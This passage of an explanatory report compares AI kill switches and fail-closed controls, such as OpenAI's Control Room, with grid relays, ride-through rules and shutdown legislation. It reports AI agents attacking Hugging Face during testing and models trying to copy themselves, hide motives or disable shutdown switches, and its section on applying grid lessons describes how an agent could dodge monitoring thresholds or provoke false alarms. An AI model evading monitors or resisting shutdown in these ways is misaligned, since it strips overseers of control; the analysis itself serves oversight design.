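Control Room can't reverse anything an agent did before the stop. It also may not end everything the agent started, because the research program can keep running after its access to the models ends. If the program has already launched a script that a model wrote, the script can finish without further output from the model, like the queued jobs that Zhu and Wang describe. To stop the script, OpenAI would have to end the process or block its access to the files.

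Containment still matters because it limits the harm an agent can do before a monitor detects it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from 18 November, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research. When containment failed and results were posted on GitHub, closing the post didn't stop other people from using them.

OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those jobs were harmless. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether automatic stops happen too often or whether the threshold is so high that they almost never happen. A useful report would give the number of automatic stops, the share that people later judged correct, and the computing time lost to the rest. The 35-second limit is OpenAI's own figure, and Clubic notes that no independent body has published a check of it.

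Control Room covers research but not the services that customers use. OpenAI says it already has other ways to take down a public model, because it runs its customer-facing services on more centralised infrastructure. A hospital using one of OpenAI's models therefore shouldn't lose access when Control Room stops an experiment or breaks down.

### Why failing closed costs less in research

If Control Room becomes unavailable, the inference engines refuse all requests until it returns. When OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system keeps working when other systems fail, so a fault elsewhere shouldn't stop research unnecessarily.

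If Control Room were available 99.9 per cent of the time, research would stop for about nine hours a year, or about 0.1 per cent of research time. That is a small loss compared with spending an extra 20 per cent on the compute Control Room monitors. Researchers can usually restart an interrupted evaluation, and training programs normally save their progress at intervals, so a short outage mostly means delay and some repeated work.

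The same nine hours could do much more harm in a hospital or a bank than in a laboratory, where a delayed experiment rarely hurts anyone outside. If an agent that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations is down, patients still need their medicine, and staff may have to do the checks by hand on the busiest night of the year. If an agent that approves a bank's payments is down, customers may be unable to buy food or pay their rent, and processing the payments the next day doesn't undo that harm.

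Failing open could also do unusually large harm in this research, because OpenAI tests models that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Stopping does little harm by comparison, so the choice is easier for OpenAI than for Microsoft, whose Entra service extends existing sessions during an outage because customers need to keep working.

Long stops are still expensive. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These pauses lasted far longer than a typical software outage, but they suggest that a laboratory competing with others would be under some pressure to avoid false triggers. Recovery could add to the delay if thousands of jobs requested authorisation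 at once when Control Room returned, as servers did after the AWS outage.

The argument also fails if a customer-facing service depends on the research system by accident. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI made a faulty change to a control system that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some of the models behind its customer-facing services. Requests to one model became less reliable for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search had many more errors for about 35 minutes. OpenAI then added safeguards to keep customer-facing services off that system.

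An operator who plans to make a permission service fail closed should first find out what depends on it. One way is to switch the service off briefly at a quiet time, with engineers standing by, and record what stops working. With a cache like Control Room's, the test would have to last longer than 35 seconds, because stored approvals could keep dependent systems working until then.

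## Protective relays that cut power during a grid emergency

When OpenAI's Control Room stops one research job, the others continue. But disconnecting one transmission line on a power grid immediately shifts its load to other lines, which may overload and be disconnected too.

A protective relay continuously measures the voltage and current on a line or generator. If the readings match a preset condition, the relay opens a circuit breaker, the heavy switch that disconnects the equipment. In the terms used earlier, the relay is an automated detector and the breaker is the enforcement point. A relay can trip in less than a tenth of a second, too fast for an operator to take part in the decision.

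### How a distance relay detects a fault

Relays on transmission lines look mainly for faults, such as the short circuit that occurs when a line touches a tree. A fault draws a very high current and pulls the voltage down. The most common type of line relay, the distance relay, divides one by the other to get the apparent impedance, measured in ohms:

Z = V / I

A low impedance reading suggests a fault, and the lower it is, the closer the fault. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, each relay has three settings, called zones. Zone 1 covers 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and trips after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment closer to the fault fails to act.

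Heavy demand also raises the current, and on a strained grid the voltage is low too. Both changes reduce the ratio of voltage to current (V/I), so an overloaded line can produce the same reading as a distant fault.

The table shows this for a line that operates at 345 kilovolts (kV) between conductors, which is 345/√3, or about 199 kV, between each conductor and the ground. Suppose the relay's zone 3 trips the line when the impedance falls below 65 ohms.

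| Situation | Voltage | Current | Impedance | Does zone 3 trip the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 199 kV | 1,000 A | 199 ohms | No |
| Overload at normal voltage | 199 kV | 2,850 A | 70 ohms | No |
| Overload at 90% of normal voltage | 179 kV | 2,850 A | 63 ohms | Yes |
| Distant fault | 120 kV | 2,000 A | 60 ohms | Yes |

The 2,850 amperes was measured on the line at the centre of the 2003 blackout, and the other figures are invented. The overload trips the line only when the voltage falls as well. The calculation omits the lag between voltage and current, which real relays also take into account.

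### The Sammis–Star line and the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, where three 345 kV lines in the area of the utility FirstEnergy touched trees between 3:05 and 3:41 pm. The relays were right to disconnect these lines because the faults were real. But much of the load then moved to the Sammis–Star line, part of the last 345 kV route into northern Ohio from the south-east.

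People had time to act. EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout* reproduces a 2004 report on the events by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The Sammis–Star line became overloaded at 3:42 pm. Around the same time, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer support staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating. At 3:56, the neighbouring grid operator PJM called to warn of the overload, but FirstEnergy couldn't confirm it, and its operators still believed the problem was on somebody else's network. FirstEnergy also used a higher rating for the line than its neighbours did.

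At 4:05:57, a zone 3 relay disconnected the line, which was carrying 130 per cent of its emergency rating. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no fault on the line and no major power swing at that moment. The relay had worked as designed, since high current and low voltage together matched the condition for a distant fault.

Over the next five minutes, 13 more important lines tripped in the same way. Some had zone 2 relays that their owners had set to reach as far as a zone 3 relay, with no added delay. Each trip put more load on the remaining lines, so one false trigger made the next more likely. The earlier expected-value comparison leaves this out because it treats the chance of a false trigger as fixed. By 4:13 pm, more than 508 generating units had shut down. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that most of the sequence occurred in its final 12 seconds.

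Without these trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes, until the heat made them sag into something below. One smaller line had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating. The task force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly widened and accelerated it. It thought that a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let operators or automatic equipment contain the problem. Automatic equipment seems more likely to have succeeded, since FirstEnergy's staff had already failed to deal with a 24-minute overload.

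### Relays that protected equipment

Other relays that afternoon protected their owners' equipment as intended. Too much current can melt a conductor, and an abnormal frequency can break turbine blades. A generator that disconnects in time avoids damage and can help restart the grid. The Perry nuclear plant, for example, was in an area around Cleveland that had lost its outside connections and had too little generation left. When the frequency dropped, the plant shut down as designed.

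Relays on two very long lines between Pennsylvania and New York reacted to an enormous power surge as if it were a fault and disconnected the lines. This helped keep the surge away from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed on. The surge also triggered a protection scheme in eastern Canada by mistake, but without limiting the damage. The scheme was designed to respond if the link to New England failed, but it cut off 380 megawatts (MW) of generation while the link was intact.

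Many generators probably disconnected too early. Some had relays that tripped at 90 per cent of normal voltage or higher. The task force doubted that low voltage alone endangered the generators, and argued that any low-voltage trip setting should be no higher than 80 per cent. A cautious setting makes sense for a plant's owner, who would have to pay for a broken turbine but only for a small part of the cost of a blackout. When hundreds of owners make the same choice, the grid loses generators when they are most needed. Nobody knows how many of the trips were unnecessary, because there was no useful information about the cause for 40 per cent of the generators that went down.

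### Data centres that counted voltage dips

In July 2024, customers' own equipment caused a similar problem in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how a lightning arrester, a part that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line at about 7 pm on 10 July. Relays correctly cut off the line. Most line faults are temporary, so automatic equipment then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end. The broken arrester caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds.

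Data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip, and the load usually returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites also counted the dips, and typically three within a minute caused a site to switch to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand that disconnected in total, about 1,260 MW left the grid at that third dip and stayed off for hours.

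Counting dips makes sense if each one is separate evidence that the grid is failing, but here one broken part caused all six. Claude Code's limit of three refusals in a row has the same weakness when the refusals share a cause. If the data centres had counted dips less than ten seconds apart as one event, they would have recorded only three events, spread over more than a minute, and the counter would not have tripped. However, a site that counted this way would also react more slowly when the grid really was failing.

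The safeguard worked for the data centres by protecting their computers from an unstable supply. But a sudden loss of demand makes the grid's voltage and frequency rise. In 2024 the rise was harmless, although operators had to adjust equipment to bring the voltage back down.

The problem recurred on a larger scale on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM put the total loss at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 per cent of its system's demand and the largest such event in its history. It brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. The second wave is more worrying than the first because the first group's protection created the disturbance that triggered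 the others' protection.

In Spain and Portugal, disconnections of generators rather than customers contributed to a full blackout on 28 April 2025. The final investigation, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections among many interacting causes. These factors raised the voltage and made more generators disconnect, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted news article. It adds that many small solar installations tripped because of high voltage, to which they can be sensitive even when the voltage on the main transmission grid is acceptable. In a press briefing, ENTSO-E described the event as the first European blackout due to excessive voltage.

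### Higher trip limits

After the 2003 blackout, NERC told owners of major lines to check that their zone 3 relays would not trip because of heavy load, even in an extreme emergency. It recommended that a relay not operate at or below 150 per cent of a line's emergency current rating, assuming 85 per cent of normal voltage and a 30-degree lag between voltage and current. The mandatory standard, PRC-023, still uses these numbers. Its first criterion applies the 150 per cent to the line's highest seasonal rating for loading that lasts about four hours.

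Sammis–Star had an emergency rating of 2,193 amperes. Under the 2004 recommendation, its relay would have had to tolerate 1.5 × 2,193, or about 3,290 amperes, at 0.85 × 199, or about 169 kV. The impedance at that point is

169,000 / 3,290 ≈ 51 ohms

A relay that trips only below 51 ohms would not have tripped during the overload in the table above, which measured 63 ohms. The higher load limit is safe because an overload takes minutes to damage a line. According to NERC's *Relay Loadability Exceptions*, the purpose is to avoid unnecessary disconnections when operators could fix the problem within the first 15 minutes.

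In the simplified example, however, a relay with the new limit would also miss the distant fault at 60 ohms. Engineers can often avoid this by using the lag between voltage and current. Current lags further behind voltage during a fault than under ordinary load, so modern digital relays can exclude the range of readings that load normally produces. NERC's *Increase Line Loadability by Enabling Load Encroachment Functions of Digital Relays* (2005) describes this as a way to carry more load without losing protection. It may work less well in the worst emergencies. On Sammis–Star, reactive power, the component of the flow that produces the lag, was almost ten times as high as earlier in the day, which would have made the load look more like a fault.

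### Rules for staying connected

A ride-through rule requires equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance, such as a voltage dip of a certain depth and length. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances, much as data centres do now. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for these plants.

Data centres don't have a binding rule yet. On 16 July 2026, six days before the disconnection in northern Virginia, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing loads. The first set is due by 31 December, but PJM says that set will not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the relays had cleared the fault normally in the July event and the data centres should have stayed connected.

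Under a ride-through rule, each owner accepts a little more risk for everyone else's benefit. A voluntary guideline may therefore have little effect on owners who worry mainly about their own machines.

### Staged load shedding

When there isn't enough power for everyone, automatic equipment can disconnect some customers to save the supply for the rest. The North American grid runs at 60 hertz (Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds generation. In the arrangement the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described in 2004, the first group of customers generally lost power at 59.3 Hz, and further groups followed if the frequency kept falling. Together the stages could shed at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand. The last stage came just above 57.5 Hz, where generators begin to disconnect to avoid damage. Utilities choose the groups in advance, so they can leave hospitals out.

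Relays need to cut demand before generators disconnect, because early generator trips can cancel out the benefit. Suppose an area that has lost its outside connections has 10,000 MW of demand, 8,000 MW of generation, and relays that can cut demand in three stages of 1,000 MW each. Two stages restore the balance. But if generators producing 1,500 MW disconnect first, demand still exceeds generation by 500 MW after all three stages, and the area blacks out.

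In the 2003 blackout, the company that supplies New York City automatically disconnected over 40 per cent of its load, but the city still lost power. Power swings were too violent for supply and demand to stay balanced, and many generators had shut down automatically in ways their owners had not coordinated with these disconnections. Most of New England, where supply and demand were already close, kept power.

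Utilities can also shed load when the voltage falls in one area. These schemes typically disconnect preselected customers in steps, starting several seconds after the voltage drops to about 90 per cent of normal. Cleveland and Akron had no such scheme in 2003, and NERC judged it highly probable that one would have confined that year's outage to their area.

Each scheme helps only with the problem it was designed to address. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports, from the investigators' earlier factual findings, that automatic load shedding took effect but couldn't stop the collapse. The problem was excessive voltage, which removing demand tends to raise.

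### Controlled reconnection

A manual reset prevents equipment from repeatedly disconnecting and reconnecting, but it can also keep a healthy site off the grid until someone is free to reconnect it. In the 2024 event, this meant hours on backup power, which is acceptable if the fuel lasts.

Automatic reconnection needs its own check. During the 2003 cascade, a line in Michigan reconnected itself less than a second after it tripped. By then its two ends were badly out of step, and the line had no device to check for this. Reconnecting in that state can damage generators, though the task force found no evidence that it did any harm in this case.

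Reconnecting large loads all at once could also destabilize the grid, much as requests for leases from servers overwhelmed the manager program in the AWS outage. NERC advises grid operators to agree in advance on how fast large customers may return. The grid operator would have to control the schedule. If 1,260 MW came back in 100 MW blocks, one every five minutes, this would take an hour, and the operator could adjust generation after each block.

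### Applying this to AI agents

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each loses its credentials if it fails to log in three times within a minute. Only a person can restore them. If a supplier's server breaks down for a minute, every agent that uses it may fail three times and lose its credentials. The company would then have to restore hundreds of agents' credentials by hand because of one fault at the supplier.

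Several of the grid's remedies would help. The detector could count failures that share a cause as one event. Agents could keep read-only access during a short disturbance. If activity had to be reduced, the detector could stop the least important agents first. Permissions could return in batches, each after a check that the disturbance was over.

The grid's long time limits are harder to apply to AI agents. Engineers can let a line run overloaded for 15 minutes because heat builds up slowly, but an agent can leak a database in seconds. A grace period therefore suits only actions that people can reverse.

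The biggest difference is that an AI agent may try to avoid its limit, which a power line never does. If a limit allows 150 per cent of an agent's normal activity, an agent that wants to cause harm can stay at 149 per cent. Giving agents different thresholds would make it less likely that one disturbance stops them all, but it would also let a misbehaving agent look for the agent with the loosest threshold and act through it. An agent might also set off harmless alarms on purpose so that staff tire of them and relax the rule. Engineers who raised their relay limits after 2003 could rely on the lines to behave as before, but an operator who wants to raise a limit after a run of false triggers should first find out whether an agent was causing them.

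## Laws and guidance that require a way to shut AI systems down

Most laws and bills about shutting down AI would require a company to be able to stop its system but leave people to decide when. They are much less specific than the mandatory standards for North American power companies, which set how much load a relay must tolerate before it disconnects a line.

### Being able to stop and having to stop

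A law can require that people be able to stop a system, or that the system stop under certain conditions even if nobody acts. None of the laws and bills below clearly requires automatic stopping, which would take a staff-independent tripwire. The train at Waterfall would have complied with a law that only required the ability to stop, because the guard could have applied the emergency brake. OpenAI could likewise have ended its September training run at any point in the two and a half hours after the alert.

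The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the model down. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill as in committee in late August.

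In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track it, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked the request by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

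California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control, and to describe in advance when they would do so. That description would have put a tripwire's condition in writing, but a person would still have had to act on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

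Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 lists backup and fail-safe plans as optional ways to make a system robust. Neither article applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as dispatching ambulances, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

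Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) requires anyone who deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. It doesn't require a way to switch the AI off, though an earlier version of the bill did.

On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents.

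| Text | Who can trigger a stop | Can it be automatic? | What must be possible to stop or restrict | Harm to dependent services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | The company, or DHS by ordering the company | Allowed, not required | Output, user access, the whole model | DHS must consider it when writing the rules |
| Senate bill, as Kennedy describes it | The company | Unclear | The model | Unclear |
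| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Allowed, not required | Training and all copies the developer controls | Developer must consider it when shutting down |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | The people overseeing the system | Allowed, not required | The system's operation | Covered only by the need for a safe state |
| Montana | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing specific | Left to the deployer's policy |
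| US agencies' guidance | The operator | Recommended | The agent, similar agents and credentials | Mainly covers work done before release |

### Who gives the order

Under the House bill, DHS could order a company to act once DHS determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and DHS would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

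The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This may rule out the incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. DHS could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they broke into another company's systems, but the text is unclear on this point.

Supporters of the bill want clear authority in place before an emergency. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* (MacKenzie), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls it a commonsense safeguard that keeps people in control. Lieu argues that the government needs a clear process for shutting down rogue models. The September incident partly supports their case, since much of the delay came from confusion over who or what should stop the run. The bill would also hold officials accountable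 by requiring DHS to report each order to Congress and allowing the company to challenge it in court.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law to deal immediately with a cyberattack. He seems right about the July attack, which had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. The bill gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it, and learning of it can take much longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, notes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

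An order would be more useful against a system that was still causing harm after days or weeks, particularly if its developer refused to stop it. The penalty for disobeying is up to $20 million a day. For a company whose model brings in $500 million in revenue a year, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine would be almost 15 times the model's daily revenue. Such a company would probably obey even an order it thought mistaken.

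The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would then have five days to decide, and the bill would treat no answer as a refusal. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week without anybody at DHS reviewing it, and longer if the company then had to go to court. The order also has no end date. If emergency orders expired after three days unless DHS renewed them, a mistaken one would end by itself. But a justified order would also lapse if the officials were on furlough, and the harmful system could start again.

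Software vendors and their customers may also disagree about who should decide to shut an AI system down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer gets to make that decision when AI is part of a business program. The EU AI Act requires the provider to build in a means of stopping the system, and the organisation using it to assign competent people to oversee it. Article 26 also requires that organisation to suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. This goes further than requiring the ability to stop the system, but it still depends on somebody noticing the risk.

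Thierer also objects that companies may meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he raised the related concern that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing only on the largest models. The danger is greater if regulators check only that a shutdown switch exists. An inspector could learn more by setting off a realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a public holiday and timing how long the company takes to stop the agent.

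### Automatic stops and restarts

The October guidance from the three US agencies comes closest to asking for a shutdown that triggers without staff. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, it recommends automatically halting the agent involved in an incident. In serious cases, it also recommends that operators suspend the training or testing of similar agents until they have strengthened their safeguards. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at an earlier NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures could develop faster than people can respond.

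The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, so it covers the situations the House bill may leave out. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under the guidance, operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or are tampered with. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.) If an operator automates the policy for monitors, the system fails closed, meaning it shuts down when its monitor stops working. Equifax's traffic inspection device failed open, so traffic continued to pass through without inspection.

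The guidance suggests detectors such as canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent should never find them. For example, an operator could leave a fake password on a server outside the agent's task and stop any agent that tries to use it. False triggers should be rare, because no legitimate task needs the password. But an agent that recognises the decoy could avoid it, so canaries can't replace other monitoring. The guidance also recommends using people and AI systems to test the monitors.

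The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that break the operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes an agent that follows a malicious instruction planted in a web page, because the guidance counts such an agent as instructed. The distinction may help investigators find the cause, but it is a poor basis for an automatic stop. A program that catches an agent copying a private database usually can't tell whether the agent is following a planted instruction, and the database needs protection in either case.

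Under the guidance, operators should disable any passwords and keys the agent may have used, rebuild affected systems from verified copies, and look for hidden ways back in. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism work. Senior leaders should allow work to resume only if they accept the remaining risk. This takes the decision away from the researcher running the experiment, but an agent stopped by mistake on a Friday night may stay off until Monday. The guidance may also apply to companies whose agents serve customers, and they would need a faster way to correct mistaken shutdowns.

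A quick shutdown can also destroy evidence. The agencies want operators to keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the environment it worked in, as far as an investigation requires. But they recommend single-use infrastructure, which an operator normally deletes after a task. An automatic stop should therefore freeze the environment, cut off its network access and credentials, and leave deletion to a person.

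### Services that depend on the system

Senator Paul objected that a kill-switch requirement could apply to search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. A hospital might well want a way to stop faulty prescription software, but it would also need to check prescriptions by other means while the software was off.

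SB 1047 addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure. It didn't require them to keep the model running or arrange a replacement. The House bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but its clause on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. An official could comply with that clause by weighing the order against the danger from the AI, without checking which hospitals use it. Adding SB 1047's requirement to the emergency clause would make officials consider such effects, although neither text covers ordinary businesses that depend on a model.

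The House bill also directs DHS to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving a service to a backup or an earlier version. If a model has 10,000 customers and each loses one unit of value for every day without it, a mistaken order to shut it down for a week would make them lose 70,000 units in total. If the suspicious activity comes from a single account, suspending only that account for a week would limit the loss to seven units, but the company must be able to tell which account is responsible.

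Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations without enough information about an AI incident may suspend far more of a system than necessary. Its guidance therefore treats the ability to observe an AI system and the ability to contain it as separate requirements. Good records can limit the disruption from a shutdown as well as help investigators. But collecting them takes preparation, and a law that required only a kill switch would give companies no reason to do it.

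A company can also limit the harm by depending less on agents. In joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. A hospital that keeps a conventional program for checking drug interactions can turn off its agent without losing those checks.

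### Copies, other providers and expiring permissions

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that an AI might resist a shutdown by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. These attempts don't show that any model has escaped, but a switch on a company's own servers can't stop a copy running elsewhere. SB 1047 reflected this limit by covering only copies under the developer's control. Similarly, if a company has published its model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model after the company shuts down its own service.

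Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible" today and compared it to shutting down the internet. This is a good argument against relying on one switch for all AI, but a weaker one against the House bill, which would only require each company to be able to stop its own models.

Stopping a model may not stop an agent that uses it. Suppose a company's purchasing agent switches to a second provider's model when the first provider's is unavailable. If the first provider shuts down its model, the agent still has its passwords and can continue buying with the second. This is helpful if the fault was in the first model, but if the agent's notes contain a planted instruction to send money to a thief, the second model may read and follow it too. To prevent the theft, the company would have to revoke the agent's access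 to the company's bank account or let that access expire.

No law or bill compared here clearly requires permissions to expire. SB 1047 and the House bill deal with stopping models. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be able to interrupt a system, but it doesn't limit how long the system's permissions last. The US agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need. The single-use infrastructure they describe acts like a lease if deleting the environment also ends its credentials, but a credential that works from other machines would need its own expiry date.

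Security specialists call more explicitly for credentials that expire. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials as a "ticking clock" that stops agents from running forever. The Mitiga executive proposes giving every agent its own short-lived credential, which the organisation can also revoke early. He criticises the federal guidance for recommending monitoring of the model, its software, the host machine and the network, but not of the identities and access tokens through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, but the criticism is sound, because an agent can't use expired tokens even if every monitor fails.

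A law could, for example, require any permission to control a power station to lapse within an hour unless somebody renewed it. But an hour might be too long for an agent that can open a circuit breaker and too short for one that balances supply overnight. The law would also have to specify whether a program could renew the permission. Large cloud and payment companies could instead set the limits themselves, as the web industry does for certificates, and refuse agents with long-lived credentials. They could adjust the limits more easily than a legislature could.

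### Revoking an agent's legal authority

An AI agent can keep a working credential after its legal authority has ended. Suppose a company authorises an agent to buy supplies until Friday, but the agent's accounts with suppliers stay open. The agent can still place orders on Saturday. Under ordinary agency law, a supplier that reasonably believed the agent still had authority may be able to hold the company to those orders.

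*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking an AI agent's legal and technical permissions. A registry would tie every AI system to an identified legal person, such as a company. A legal document that software can read would set out what the system may do, and a program would check each action against it. If the company revoked the agent's legal authority, the credentials derived from it would also become invalid. In the example, one revocation would end the agent's access to all five suppliers, as long as each supplier checked that the authority was still valid before accepting an order.

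The authority could also have an end date. The agent's power to buy would then end on Friday night, even if the purchasing department had gone home. This is a lease with legal effect, and it would give both sides a clear record of when the authority ended.

The proposal relies on private arrangements such as contracts as well as on legislation, so companies could adopt parts of it before a government required it. But it does little about a supplier that never checks the registry. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and testing it in practice is still an open question. Suppliers that accept only registered agents would refuse a copy of the agent running elsewhere, but others might not. Suppliers would also have to decide whether to accept or refuse agents when the registry was down.

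Existing law may already push companies towards similar measures. Blycha and colleagues argue that no responsible director could approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority, because harm from agents that exceed their instructions is now foreseeable. Courts have tested little of this reasoning on AI agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If the state wins, AI companies may have to show that their methods for stopping agents work in practice, whether or not Congress passes either bill.
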